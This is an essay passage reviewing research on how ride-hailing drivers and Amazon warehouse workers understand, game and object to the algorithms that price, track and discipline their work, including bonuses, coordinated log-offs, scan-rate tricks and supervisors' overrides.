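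Even comparing notes can mislead drivers if the company is experimenting on them. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups different versions of a feature and compares the results, so two drivers could reach opposite conclusions about the app and each be right about their own version. *FairFare* notes that Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test features and pricing in ways it doesn't describe, and Zhang cites reports of undisclosed tests that can reduce workers' earnings. Neither source shows how often drivers are subject to such tests.

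The most detailed research on learning under hidden rules is about freelancers who find clients online, not drivers. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), the management scholar Hatim Rahman spent more than three years interviewing people on one freelancing platform, collecting documents and observing it as a registered user. Nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, so the platform introduced a new score and kept its criteria secret. In his summary, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman reports that some freelancers' scores fell after a project in which nothing seemed to have gone wrong, while others' rose or stayed the same. Even the highest-rated freelancers couldn't work out why. When someone thought they had, they found it hard to confirm because the algorithm had changed or seemed to work differently for other people.

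Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their response depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had already dropped. Rahman's dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), calls this "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions made any difference. Drivers may be better placed to check, since they complete many trips in the time a freelancer takes to finish one project. But they have the same difficulty linking a change in their offers to something they did.

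*The Experimental Hand* (Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran, 2023) studied experiments on one of the world's largest digital labour platforms, again one for freelancers. Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* reports that the platform tested ways of scoring work, listing skills on profiles and letting freelancers communicate with clients, and that the tests affected how much work people got. The platform began with open experiments, moved on to concealed ones and ended with what Rahman and colleagues call "unbounded" ones. Workers had more autonomy at first and then less, and eventually they treated having less as normal. People in that position may know that a platform experiments on them but have stopped looking for the effects.

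### How much drivers know

There is good evidence that drivers know the app is steering them, at least through the parts they can see. They recognise that promotions are meant to get them to work when they would rather not, and one of Nagaraj Rao and colleagues' interviewees compared the app to a casino. Drivers are less able to recognise steering in a particular offer, and they may not notice a concealed experiment at all.

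Drivers may also misjudge the app's effect on them. More than half of the drivers in Lee and colleagues' study said that surge information didn't influence them, which is hard to assess without comparing their accounts with records of where they drove. Several of the study's findings suggest that drivers did respond to the app in other ways. For example, they felt pressure to keep their acceptance rates high and accepted as many trips as they could. Burawoy's point about players who know the rules of their game therefore still applies.

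Drivers know only part of how the app steers them. They understand ratings fairly well and have learned some rules about surge pricing and assignment, but they don't know how the app weighs different factors. Most outsiders don't know either. According to *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025), a study of Chicago, even researchers have difficulty pinpointing why some drivers earn more than others, because pricing, matching and ranking methods are undisclosed.

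Drivers most clearly lack proof, except in individual cases where they have kept their own records. Uber once halved a Texas driver's pay for a trip after the passenger complained about the route. The driver sent in dash-cam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber gave him his money back. But a camera can't show how software set a fare. To establish patterns in pay, Binns and colleagues needed 1.5 million trips from 258 drivers, and the business scholar Len Sherman used records of 50,000 rides by three drivers, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*. Drivers in seven European countries are now part of a collective action in Amsterdam over Uber's pay and work allocation (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*), a case that an individual driver could hardly assemble from her own phone.

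A better study of what drivers know would sample them at random rather than from forums, and would compare their beliefs with the company's logs. Researchers could switch off the log-off messages for some drivers, ask the others how much the messages affect their hours, and compare the answers with the measured difference. That would test whether drivers can see how the app steers their own behaviour. To test whether they know how the app works, researchers could show them pairs of past offers with the pay hidden and ask which paid more. If veterans did no better than newcomers, drivers would be learning very little from experience.

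Neither test would show whether drivers can catch a fault, which is what matters most for oversight. To test that, researchers could insert pricing errors into a small share of offers, with the drivers' consent and full compensation, and count how many the drivers report. They would also have to count false alarms, because a driver who reports every fare will catch every error. Drivers who had agreed to such a test would probably be more alert than usual, so a poor result would be stronger evidence than a good one. The company would have to cooperate, or a court or regulator would have to compel it.

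## Whether drivers' games and workarounds correct the app

Drivers find ways around the app whether or not they can explain how it works. They turn down trips, ask passengers to cancel and switch off their phones at agreed times, and some earn more as a result. But these tactics count as correcting the app only if they also help other drivers, or at least alert somebody who could change the rules.

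### Two games

For *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, carried out 136 interviews with 63 ride-hailing drivers in 23 North American cities. She and an assistant also worked as drivers for 160 hours, and she took notes on 112 rides as a passenger. Most of the drivers didn't know any others, and one told her he saw them only as icons on the passenger app. Unlike Burawoy's machine operators, who learned their game from each other, Cameron's drivers made up their own rules, but she found that nearly all of them were playing one of two games.

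In the relational game, drivers try to please their passengers. One driver kept chargers, blankets, an umbrella and water in the car, and once fed summer sausage to two hungry football fans. Drivers win by earning high ratings and compliments, which they can check in the app at any time. One man spent two months trying to raise his rating from 4.8 to 4.9, although the company required only a rating in the mid-4s and the extra tenth had no concrete benefit.

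These drivers also tended to follow the app's suggestions about where to drive and which trips to take. One accepted 98% or 99% of requests. They called the algorithms "fair" and "fantastic" while admitting they had no idea how the algorithms worked, and one credited his earnings to "God and the algorithm". Another learned that the company offered different bonuses to different drivers and said it didn't bother him, since he usually got his. Their trust had spread beyond what they could check. A high rating is decent evidence that passengers like the driver, but it is no evidence that the app assigns trips fairly.

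In the efficiency game, drivers try to earn as much as possible in as little time as possible. The app measures this poorly, because it doesn't show whether a driver got the best trip available and leaves out petrol, unpaid waiting and wear on the car. Efficiency players therefore kept their own spreadsheets and paper ledgers, checked their fares and logged their calls to support. Some also manipulated the app to get better trips.

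These drivers look much more like overseers because they kept their own records and were suspicious of the company, and they did catch errors. Cameron asked the company to correct her fares so often that she logged each request as "No boost", meaning that a promised bonus was missing. The errors kept coming, so even if the company paid every claim, her requests corrected her pay but left the software unchanged.

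Drivers' suspicions can also be wrong. One driver was a few trips short of a bonus at four in the morning when he got a 50-minute trip and then an hour-long one. He concluded that the company had programmed the app to make the bonus as hard as possible to reach. He may have been right, or there may have been few other passengers at that hour, and he couldn't tell which from his own records.

Cameron couldn't explain why a driver played one game and not the other. Neither work history nor financial dependence predicted it. Her interviewees had been driving for 14 months on average, in an industry where most people leave within six, so she probably missed many drivers who soon became dissatisfied and quit.

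A driver can also abandon a game. One enthusiastic relational player described himself as the company's partner until it suspended him over a dubious complaint. It reinstated him, but he said he had finally realised his situation, and he soon left. He had found a fault in how the company handled complaints, but his leaving protected only him and did not help other drivers with dishonest passengers.

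### A hundred small choices

In a seven-year study of ride-hailing published in 2024, Cameron argues that the relational players and the efficiency players both consent to the system, though the efficiency players might seem to resist it. According to the summary of the study in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, drivers use "engagement" tactics, such as following the app's nudges, and "deviance" tactics, such as manipulating the data they feed into it. Both kinds of tactic leave drivers feeling skilful and in charge while bringing their efforts into line with the platform's goals.

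The way the app divides up the work explains this. A driver decides whether to accept a trip, whether to follow the suggested route, whether to chat and how to rate the passenger. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. These choices are real, because the driver can decline a trip and sees what happens when she does. With practice she gets better at choosing, and she can reasonably take credit for a good night. But her choices are limited. She can refuse a fare, for instance, but the app doesn't prompt her to evaluate the formula behind it. Meanwhile she stays online, which is one of the company's main objectives.

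In a podcast for Knowledge at Wharton, Cameron gave an example of a driver playing against the app. The driver, who worked in a college town, thought that airport trips paid too little. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, he parked in front of the dormitories and declined trips until he got one to the airport for $160 instead of the usual $40. He had good reason to think he had outsmarted the app, though we can't tell how much of the increase he caused on such a busy day. The company still had a driver waiting where it needed one, and it hadn't changed how it priced airport trips.

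If following the rules and breaking them both count as consent, it is hard to see what a driver could do, short of quitting, that would count against the theory. Cameron defines consent as enthusiastic compliance with the rules, but some drivers probably stay because the work pays better than the petrol station, and put up with the rules without any enthusiasm. The stories that companies tell about the work may matter too. Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025), in *Selling the self*, write that platforms attract workers by drawing on American ideals of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship, even though many of those workers' experiences are nothing like a flourishing entrepreneur's. Minotakis goes further and denies that algorithmic management produces consent of the kind Burawoy described, because it relies so heavily on surveillance and hidden decisions.

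Readers can accept what Cameron found out about choice without settling the dispute about consent. On her own worst night, she sat near Dupont Circle in Washington for three hours in the rain, logged in but getting no trips, while she watched people climb into other cars. Support told her that she was eligible for rides. The next day the company apologised and said that something had been down. Cameron had noticed a real fault well before support acknowledged it, just by looking through her windscreen, but none of her choices in the app let her get it fixed that night.

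### How a bonus prices refusal

Most drivers can come no closer to objecting than declining a trip, and companies penalise this in several ways. *Gamification and work games* (Vasudevan and Chan, 2022) studied the driver app that Uber launched in 2018, using 157 discussions on the forum UberPeople.net, screenshots, drivers' tutorial videos and Uber's publicity. Under a new kind of surge pricing, drivers who had earned a surge payment received it only if they accepted the next trip. Drivers also had to accept 85% of requests over 30 days to see a trip's length and direction before deciding whether to take it.

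Vasudevan and Chan use the video-game term "grinding" for working steadily through repetitive tasks to reach such rewards. One driver spent nearly a week completing a single quest. Another described losing track of time, and a third compared the job to an addiction because drivers found themselves accepting quests and shared rides that weren't worth it. These accounts are fairly direct evidence that gamification can weaken some people's self-control.

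Knowing about the effect doesn't always help. In *Chasing the Pink*, Mason (2019) describes how her rating as a Lyft driver dropped from 4.91 to 4.79 without explanation. She spent weeks driving as much as she could, with a car full of snacks, until it reached 4.93. She knew that a rating above 4.6 made no difference to her pay, but writes, "It works on me, even though I know better."

A bonus can hide a driver's objection to a fare even when she is in full control of herself. Suppose the app offers her $5 for a trip that takes 20 minutes, and she values that time at $8. Accepting would leave her $3 worse off, so she should decline, which gives the company some evidence that the fare is too low. Now suppose that declining would also forfeit a $9 streak bonus. Accepting would then bring her $14 for time worth $8, leaving her $6 better off than declining. If she accepts, the company records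 that a driver took a $5 fare, although she still thinks it is too low.

Without the bonus, we could infer from her acceptance that the fare was at least $8. With the $9 bonus at stake, she would accept the trip even if it paid nothing, because she would still come out $1 ahead. So no one can tell from her acceptance whether the fare was reasonable or a software error had set it to zero. The effect depends on how close she is to finishing the streak. If accepting gave her only a one-in-three chance of getting the bonus, it would be worth $3 to her on average, and she would be indifferent at a fare of $5.

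For her, the bonus is part of the price, and she is happy with the total, but drivers without a streak may get the same $5 offer. The company knows how large the bonus is and could allow for it when analysing acceptances, though it would have to guess how likely each driver thought she was to earn it. Anyone who treats the raw acceptance rate as a measure of approval will overestimate how many drivers find the fares themselves acceptable.

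Accepting may even make the next bonus worse. Mason found that the more often she hit her targets, the higher Lyft set the next ones. Her weekly bonuses had once been around $100 to $220, but she was later offered $63 for 34 rides, or about $1.85 a ride. Better offers sometimes came back when she hadn't driven for a while. Drivers on the Uber forum likewise said that completing a challenge brought offers of less money for more work. Lyft doesn't disclose how it sets these challenges, so this is the drivers' interpretation. Burawoy's operators kept to their ceiling so that management wouldn't raise the targets, and they could see who was going over it, whereas a driver who holds back can't tell whether others are doing the same.

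### Workarounds and the records they leave

Many drivers on the forum fought back through games, which Vasudevan and Chan call "oppositional play". In "Mario Karting", a driver enters a surge zone, secures the extra payment and then leaves to use it on an ordinary trip in a neighbouring town. In "longhauling", the driver takes a longer route than Uber suggests. The passenger has already agreed a price, so the extra pay comes out of Uber's share, and some drivers posted screenshots with Uber's loss circled. In "shuffling", the driver waits near the pickup point but avoids the passenger for five minutes, then collects a $5 no-show fee.

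Drivers defended shuffling as a way of evening things up with Uber, but the passenger pays for it. Other drivers on the forum objected that it was unfair to honest colleagues and might get everyone punished. Shuffling also leaves a false record. Anyone at Uber who looks at the trip will see an unreliable passenger, when the driver's complaint was often that shared rides paid too little.

Cameron and Rahman's *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* compares ride-hailing drivers with freelancers on an online marketplace, and the tactics it describes have the same problem. The ride-hailing half draws on Cameron's fieldwork with the same number of drivers as her other research, over much the same years, so it doesn't independently confirm its findings. But it adds a useful account of when drivers can resist.

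Drivers have the most freedom before a trip starts. A driver can ring the passenger on the pretext of confirming the pickup to find out the destination or whether the passenger is in a bad mood. If she doesn't want the trip, she can press the passenger to cancel, which protects her record and, at an airport, her place in the queue. During the trip she must be more careful, because the passenger will soon rate her. Some drivers who expected a bad rating ended the trip in the app shortly before the destination. This prevented the rating, but they lost part of the fare and their insurance cover for the last stretch. After a trip, drivers could only give the passenger a low rating in return, hoping the two would cancel out, or file a dispute, which workers on both platforms regarded as a "Hail Mary".

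So a driver can refuse a trip fairly easily before it starts, when she knows little about it. Once it is over, she knows exactly what went wrong but has less power to do anything about it, because she needs the company to believe her. One driver convinced the company with video showing that he had checked his passenger's name and destination, and got his money back.

Most of the covert tactics depend on the company not finding out what happened. When a driver talks a passenger into cancelling, the records show a passenger who changed their mind. When a freelancer splits one project into two contracts to collect two five-star ratings, future clients see two satisfied customers. People who expect the company to ignore or punish an honest objection have good reason to use these tactics. But their objections then reach the company as misleading data, and a system that learns from those data could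 get worse.

Some drivers leave the app. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* reports on research by Emma McDaid and colleagues, who found drivers building private transport businesses with customers they had met through Uber. Leaving may be the best outcome for those drivers, but the app loses some of the people most able to say what is wrong with it.

### Switching off together

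A coordinated log-off looks more promising, since it involves many drivers and affects prices directly. Sophos News (2017) reports that Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 forum posts. They found drivers organising mass "switch-offs", which the University of Warwick describes as a way to create a local shortage that triggers surge pricing. In one exchange quoted by PBS, a driver urged others to stay logged off until the surge came. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week.

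That exchange shows that drivers proposed log-offs, but not how often they worked. Mason regularly saw drivers propose them and never saw one succeed, although she notes that published research reports occasional successes. Log-offs are likely to be fragile because each driver does best by staying online for the higher fare while the others log off, and the surge fades as drivers come back.

Even a successful log-off doesn't correct the pricing. The software is responding as designed to a shortage that the drivers have faked. If the ordinary fare is too low, it is just as low an hour later, and passengers have paid more in the meantime. The surge may also attract drivers who weren't in on the plan and arrive after the higher fares have ended. Mason points out that a log-off could be seen as an old-fashioned work stoppage. She thinks it hasn't become one because, as Burawoy argued, a player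 who wins by manipulating the game becomes more committed to playing it.

A strike can involve the same action. In *The Sharing Economy's 'First Strike'*, Burns describes Uber drivers in at least five cities who turned off their apps on the same day to protest their working conditions and shrinking share of the company's profits. The strikers wanted Uber to know why they had stopped and what needed to change, whereas a log-off meant to game the app works best if the company mistakes it for an ordinary shortage of drivers.

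### Objections that changed the app

There are cases in which companies changed their apps after drivers objected, but drivers' tricks had little to do with the clearest ones.

The 2018 redesign of Uber's app is the best-documented case. In early 2017, Bloomberg published a video of Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, arguing with a driver who said that Uber's policies and rate cuts had cost him nearly $100,000. Vasudevan and Chan report that about 30% of drivers were leaving each quarter, which was becoming too expensive. Uber then rebuilt the app and presented the new version as an answer to drivers' complaints about transparency, autonomy and flexibility. So complaints and departures did lead Uber to change the app, once there were enough of them to cost it money.

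But Uber decided which complaints to answer and how. Vasudevan and Chan argue that it treated drivers' dissatisfaction as a problem of transparency and didn't address the broader issue of fair pay. Uber also used some of the new transparency as a reward to steer drivers, who had to keep accepting trips to see where the next one was going.

California is a second case. After the state passed AB5, a law that made it harder to classify workers as independent contractors, Uber dropped its acceptance-rate requirement for seeing trip information there but kept it elsewhere. This changed the rule for every driver in the state, which Mario Karting had not done. In 2021, after pickup times had risen, Uber brought back a milder version, the rule about accepting five of the last ten requests. If Uber was right to blame the delays on drivers' refusals, drivers probably hadn't wanted many of the trips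 they accepted under the old rule. This is roughly what the invented example would predict, although other things in California also changed over those years.

Companies also fix faults that drivers exploit. Drivers used to be able to get the app to match them with a passenger already in their car, but Cameron reports that this stopped working. In this case, someone who could change the system did learn of the workaround, and the change took an option away from drivers. A company has more reason to act quickly on loopholes that cost it money than on errors that cost drivers money.

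Individual complaints sometimes succeed, but they can take too long. One of Cameron's interviewees lost access to the app for three days because of something he had supposedly said to a woman. By the time the company apologised and explained that the system had confused him with another driver, he had missed a utility bill. The company corrected his record, but its apology doesn't show whether anyone looked for other drivers with the same problem.

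McDaid suggests involving drivers in designing the controls. Uber's app marked their driving with green ticks, amber dots and red crosses, and many of the drivers she studied didn't know what would happen if they collected too many crosses. Consulting drivers would probably have revealed this with little effort, and nobody would have had to quit before the problem was noticed.

Researchers could settle much of this with the companies' own records. They could take a sample of faults that drivers reported, such as missing bonuses, and check how long each fault kept affecting drivers who hadn't complained. If the faults usually ended for everyone soon after the first few reports, drivers would be correcting the app far more than their stories suggest. If only the people who complained got their money back, drivers would be correcting only their own pay. For workarounds, researchers could count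 how often the company changed the rule that drivers were trying to avoid and how often it merely blocked the workaround.

A company could test whether penalties for declining trips suppress useful objections. For several weeks, it would let a random group of drivers decline trips without losing bonuses or information, and compare their refusals with those of other drivers. It would deliberately underprice some of the trips it offered to both groups, and make up the difference afterwards. If the first group declined the underpaid trips much more often than the correctly priced ones, and the second group accepted both about equally often, the penalties would be suppressing evidence the company could have used to find its own mistakes.

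## How warehouse tracking affects judgement and willingness to object

A ride-hailing driver can object to a fare by declining the trip, often without speaking to anyone. A warehouse worker who thinks her productivity record is wrong usually has to tell a supervisor, who may also be deciding whether to discipline her. Her silence could mean that she hasn't noticed a problem, doesn't much mind it, or is afraid to object. An employer who protected complainants from retaliation would hear more from frightened workers, but not from workers who see nothing to complain about.

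Most of the research is about Amazon, which employs an estimated 29% of US warehouse workers (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023, *Pain Points*). Like drivers, these workers aren't appointed to oversee the tracking system, but their supervisors can correct its records and sometimes stop a warning.

### What the scanner records

In an Amazon fulfilment centre, where the company stores goods and assembles orders, most workers scan barcodes all day. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) explains how these scans create a record of their work. A worker logs in by scanning her badge. To collect an item for an order, she scans a container, the item's location and then the item. The system uses the time of each scan to calculate her rate, which she can see on a screen as she works. Workers said that Amazon expected new pickers, who collect the items, to handle over 200 an hour (at most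 18 seconds per item), and that the figure rose to 420 in peak seasons (less than nine seconds per item).

A long enough gap between scans counts as "time off task", which Amazon has since renamed "idle time". Workers variously estimated that the system flagged a gap after two to five minutes. One said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

The scans show that someone stopped but not why. A conveyor may have broken down, or the scanner may have logged the worker out while she was walking to a shelf. People who restock stations, clear away empty containers or train colleagues may scan almost nothing, so someone has to enter a code by hand to show that they are working. One worker who trained others said that without the code she would appear to be doing nothing. A worker's scan rate is also a poor measure of effort. One picker said she collected a large batch of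 chocolate bars first to build up her rate, which gave her time for heavy items like popcorn machines.

Warehouse workers can spot some of these errors more easily than drivers can, since someone who spent twenty minutes waiting for a conveyor to restart knows that she wasn't slacking. But she first has to know that the record exists. Some of the workers in Cheon and Erickson's study found out only by chance or from others that the system was tracking them. One began to wonder in his first week, when managers kept telling him how many packages he had done. Workers had little chance to talk on the job, so they learned more about the system from online forums than from the people around them.

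### What supervisors can see and change

A supervisor can follow each worker's rate on a laptop. *Trabajo y gamificación en la plataforma Amazon* (Cerón Hernández, 2026) cites a supervisor at a warehouse in Mexico who said the system showed him the time between a person's scans and began to mark it as dead time after five minutes. He would have to ask to find out what had happened.

Cheon and Erickson use the term "context probers" for managers who ask workers to explain gaps in their tracked time. If the manager believes the worker's explanation, he can clear the time from her record. Otherwise he can give her a warning, even when the equipment was at fault. One worker, whose record wrongly showed an hour's break, said she was lucky to be on good terms with management. A less popular worker with the same evidence might have had more trouble.

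Amazon has given two accounts of the supervisor's role that are hard to reconcile at first. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) quotes one of them, from a company lawyer's letter to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system generated warnings and terminations over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". According to the passage of the letter quoted by the NZ Herald, a worker who received two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within 12 months would automatically get a termination notice. CBS News reported that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore site for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce.

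Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* likewise describes managers who reviewed workers' explanations every day and could stop a warning if they were satisfied. Amazon categorically denied that it fired workers automatically.

Both descriptions can be true if the software issues a warning unless a supervisor steps in. The supervisor can then prevent a mistake, but only by acting, and a busy or indifferent supervisor can let the warning go out. To judge how well this works as oversight, we would need to know not only that supervisors can stop warnings, but how many they stopped and how many they let through even though the worker had a good explanation.

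Labour board records described by Claims Journal contain more than 600 notices to workers, some of them positive. A worker in New Jersey received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for being off task for six minutes that shift. Another notice concerned someone who had met 94% of a productivity goal. It isn't clear whether the notices are representative.

Supervisors are also judged by numbers. A worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers moved hours around in the system to avoid showing poor throughput (the volume handled per hour worked). If so, the people who correct the record sometimes have a reason to falsify it. None of the interviewees was a manager, so this is a worker's accusation. Some interviewees had helped managers, though, and noticed a change in themselves. One who assigned work to pickers tried to vary their tasks, but on the busiest days she left someone picking for ten hours and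 forgot to say hello. She still cared about people, but she was trying to get through the day's orders, and her screen showed rates.

An employee in the human resources department of the Mexican warehouse told Cerón Hernández that the rates were very high and amounted to exploitation. So at least one person on management's side saw a problem with the targets, but that evidently hadn't been enough to change them.

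### Harsh tracking and critical workers

A study published in 2023 found that the most closely tracked Amazon warehouse workers were the most critical, whereas we might expect them to be the least critical if tracking dulled people's judgement. Two sociologists at US universities surveyed workers for 14 months from June 2020, recruiting them through Facebook advertisements. They received 669 responses, analysed 558 and interviewed 46 workers by telephone.

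The survey combined several questions into each of four measures:

- Surveillance: whether technology tracked workers' speed and location, and whether they felt watched.
- Coercion: exhaustion, compulsory overtime, schedules that interfered with private life, penalties for missing targets, and colleagues' fear of talking about certain things.
- Alienation: feeling like part of the machinery, looking forward only to being paid, and having to force oneself to go to work.
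- Opposition: believing, for instance, that corporations benefit owners and managers at workers' expense, and being willing to join an organisation that would defend workers' rights.

People who reported more surveillance were more opposed, with a coefficient of 0.446. The sociologists then tested whether coercion and alienation could explain the link. In their full model, each extra point of surveillance was associated with 1.103 more points of coercion, each point of coercion with 0.820 more points of alienation, and each point of alienation with 0.690 more points of opposition. Multiplying the three gives about 0.62 points of opposition per point of surveillance. The researchers constructed these scales, so the figures show how the measures move together, not how angry anyone was. Once the model included alienation, neither surveillance nor coercion had a statistically significant direct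 link to opposition.

On this reading, surveillance turns people against the company only indirectly. It lets managers run a harsher workplace, which makes people dislike the work and, in turn, become more critical of corporations.

Workers with under six months at Amazon were less critical than those with at least two years, scoring 0.407 points lower on opposition after the model controlled for the other measures. The sociologists plausibly suggest that people learn to be critical through experience, but the two groups may have held different views from the start. The longer-serving workers had all joined before the pandemic, while most of the newcomers joined during it, when Amazon was hiring people who had lost very different jobs.

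Workers' finances also seemed to affect their willingness to object. The sociologists classed 23% of respondents as financially strained because they had no emergency savings, had missed bills in the past month and had gone without medical care they couldn't afford. Surveillance was associated with coercion, and coercion with alienation, in this group much as among other respondents. But each additional point of alienation was associated with only 0.533 points more opposition among strained workers, compared with 0.836 among the rest, a statistically significant difference (p = .040). Strained workers disliked harsh conditions as much as their colleagues did, but were less inclined to blame the company.

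Some interviewees who had struggled with money spoke well of Amazon. A man in New Jersey used to pay his bills only when his creditors threatened to cut him off. Now that he could pay them, he had only good things to say about the company. A woman in California was behind on her property taxes and had suffered two serious injuries at work, and she was thankful that Amazon had hired her.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the statistical result. It appeared only among people who had all three hardships. When the sociologists tested each hardship separately, they found no significant difference between the groups. With several possible definitions of strain, one result at p = .040 could easily be due to chance.

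The rest of the model has a more basic weakness, because the survey asked each person all its questions at once. Someone who already distrusted corporations might have described the same supervisor as more coercive. The sociologists tried to address this by looking at differences in coercion that came from the type of facility people worked in, since their opinions couldn't have caused those differences. The pattern held, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the type of facility could affect opinions in other ways, such as through how heavy the work is.

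Recruitment may also have biased the results. Black and Hispanic workers made up only about a third of the sample, although they are a majority of Amazon's blue-collar workforce. Weighting corrected the proportions, but the workers who responded may still have differed from those who didn't. Comments under the recruitment advertisements suggested that some workers were afraid and distrusted the researchers. If frightened workers stayed away, the survey probably makes Amazon look better than it should.

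Workers' "opposition" may not show whether they can oversee the software, since a worker can believe that Amazon underpays her without knowing whether its software counted her break correctly. The interviews come closer to showing what an overseer does. Rick, who worked in Pennsylvania, explained that if his equipment broke and he went to get a replacement, the time would count against him unless he kept track of it. He had found a flaw in the record and knew what evidence he needed to dispute it.

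Even the fiercest critics seldom resisted openly. In interviews, workers said this was because they feared retaliation and needed the wage. One said management would shut down anyone who even began to say the word "union". The survey can't show how much of this silence was due to fear, because it combined fear of speaking with tiredness and overtime in a single measure. Of the five coercion questions, respondents agreed least, on average, with the one about colleagues being afraid to talk.

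### Tricks that keep the rate up

Many workers who don't complain about the tracking system trick it instead. Cheon spent two years studying how they do this, mainly by reading three online communities run by Amazon workers. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. She had no direct access to the warehouses, and many workers she approached refused to talk, some because they didn't believe she was independent of Amazon.

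The tricks show how well some workers understand the record. One worker, who had ten copies of a book to put away, scanned the book and the shelf ten times in a row and then shelved the whole pile, which made the work look very fast. Another printed barcodes and scanned them in one place to save walking. Pickers who got a spread-out route logged out for five minutes, until the system reassigned it. Others opened a menu on the screen before going to the toilet, because time in the menu didn't count as a gap between scans.

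Cheon and Erickson describe most of this as "active consenting-resistance", in which workers deceive the software but accept the goal of a high rate. In "passive consenting-resistance", workers break a rule, for example by resting on a case of water where there are no chairs, and hope nobody notices. "Non-consenting resistance" describes workers who refuse to take part at all, such as those who hide in the toilets or use a fake location to clock in before they arrive.

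Burawoy's idea of consent, which they adopt, fits the person shelving books fairly well, since that person may enjoy beating the clock, but it fits less well for someone who opens a menu so that she can use the toilet. Finding a way to live with the rule is not evidence that she thinks toilet breaks should count against her.

Cheon and Erickson thought that publishing the tricks was unlikely to lead Amazon to block them, since the ones they had heard about (they suspected workers had kept others to themselves) were largely in line with management's interest in high productivity. This makes the tricks a poor way of correcting the system. If a picker passes a badly planned route to a colleague, the route stays the same and the colleague has to walk it.

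The tricks can also make the record less accurate and hurt other workers. Someone who scans from a sheet of printed barcodes appears to collect items faster than anyone could by following the instructions. If managers use recorded speeds to decide what is reasonable, her trick makes an unreasonable target look achievable. Workers at an Amazon warehouse near Poznań in Poland similarly worried that fast colleagues raised the norm for everyone. One used to yell at a quick colleague to slow down, pointing out that they were paid by the month, not by the item. *Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism* (Miszczyński and Zanoni, 2025) reports that attempts to coordinate against the algorithm failed there, partly because temporary workers kept arriving and leaving.

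### Levels, prizes and virtual dragons

Amazon has also added games of its own. The Washington Post's *‘MissionRacer’* (2019) described an experiment, meant to make the work less tedious, in which workers raced virtual dragons or sports cars by filling real orders, or built castles together. According to NDTV, employees in at least one warehouse used their high scores to press managers for "Swag Bucks", which they could spend on Amazon-branded goods. Vice's *Amazon is expanding its dystopian games for warehouse workers* reported that players could later earn virtual narwhals and dinosaurs.

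Amazon told the Daily Dot that employees enjoyed the games and could play anonymously or not at all. This answers part of the worry, but workers who decline to play are still under pressure to meet the rate. The games may just make a dull shift pass more quickly. Amazon could test whether they also make workers less critical of their targets by introducing the games at randomly chosen workstations first and asking everyone the same questions about the rate. Comparing workers who chose to play with those who didn't would be less useful, because those who like the job may be more likely to play.

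Managers in the Mexican warehouse used game-like features to help judge workers. Cerón Hernández worked there for ten weeks in 2020, moving between tasks such as shelving, picking and packing. Each worker had a level from 1 to 5. Workers at the lowest level had to process about 150 items an hour, while those at the highest might have to process 500, with less tolerance for mistakes. High scores could bring gifts, meals out or access to new roles, but not significantly better conditions. Low scores or too many errors could lead to unpaid days off, suspension or dismissal.

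Cerón Hernández argues that this tracking system produces consent because workers take pride in their scores and compete with each other. Some probably did, but success could earn them a free meal and failure could get them dismissed, so we can't tell from their effort alone which they were responding to. One woman who shelved goods said she constantly feared being reprimanded or losing her job, and that some colleagues avoided going to the toilet to save time. She described workers who complied with the system, but gave no sign that they enjoyed it.

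### Seeing harm and reporting it

Gutelius and Pinto, at the University of Illinois Chicago, asked workers more directly what they noticed and whether they felt able to report it. They surveyed 1,484 current Amazon workers from 451 facilities between April and August 2023. They too recruited through Facebook and weighted the answers to match the workforce by gender, race and ethnicity.

In a survey of Amazon workers, 77% said technology could tell, always or most of the time, when they weren't actively working, compared with 47% in a separate survey of hourly workers across the warehouse industry. Among the Amazon workers, 45% found it hard to keep up with the pace, and 44% couldn't take breaks when they needed to. Overall, 41% said they had been injured while working at Amazon. The figure was 53% among those who felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, and 26% among those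 who never did. Pressure may well cause injuries, but an injury may also make the same target harder to meet and so increase the pressure a worker feels.

Workers' views about safety depended heavily on their own experience. Almost two-thirds of workers said safety was a high priority at Amazon, but only 38% of those who thought the job had damaged their physical health agreed, compared with 80% of everyone else. Many of those who saw no problem were probably describing their own experience honestly, but a manager who relied on the majority's opinion would miss the harm that other workers reported.

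Workers also disagreed about why Amazon monitored them. While 45% thought it was mainly to control or discipline them, 36% thought it was mainly to develop their skills. Among workers with more than three years at the company, 52% chose control or discipline. The same pattern appeared in the earlier survey, which covered a different period, so it is harder to attribute entirely to pandemic hiring. It could still reflect which workers stay. But if the most critical workers tend to leave first, those who remain should seem more contented, so departures may make the change look smaller than it is.

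Most workers felt free to report health and safety concerns, but those with the most to report were the least likely to feel that way. The share was three-quarters overall, 67% among workers who had been injured, and 61% among those who said the job had harmed their physical health.

Fear kept some injured Amazon workers from reporting their injuries, but perhaps fewer than the harshest accounts of the company suggest. About a third of injured workers hadn't reported their injury. A quarter of those gave fear of negative consequences as a reason, or roughly 8% of all injured workers. More than half of those who didn't report said the injury wasn't serious. That can be a mistake with injuries from repeated movements, which often get worse slowly. In such cases, workers fail to report partly because they misjudge the injury, not because they are afraid to speak up.

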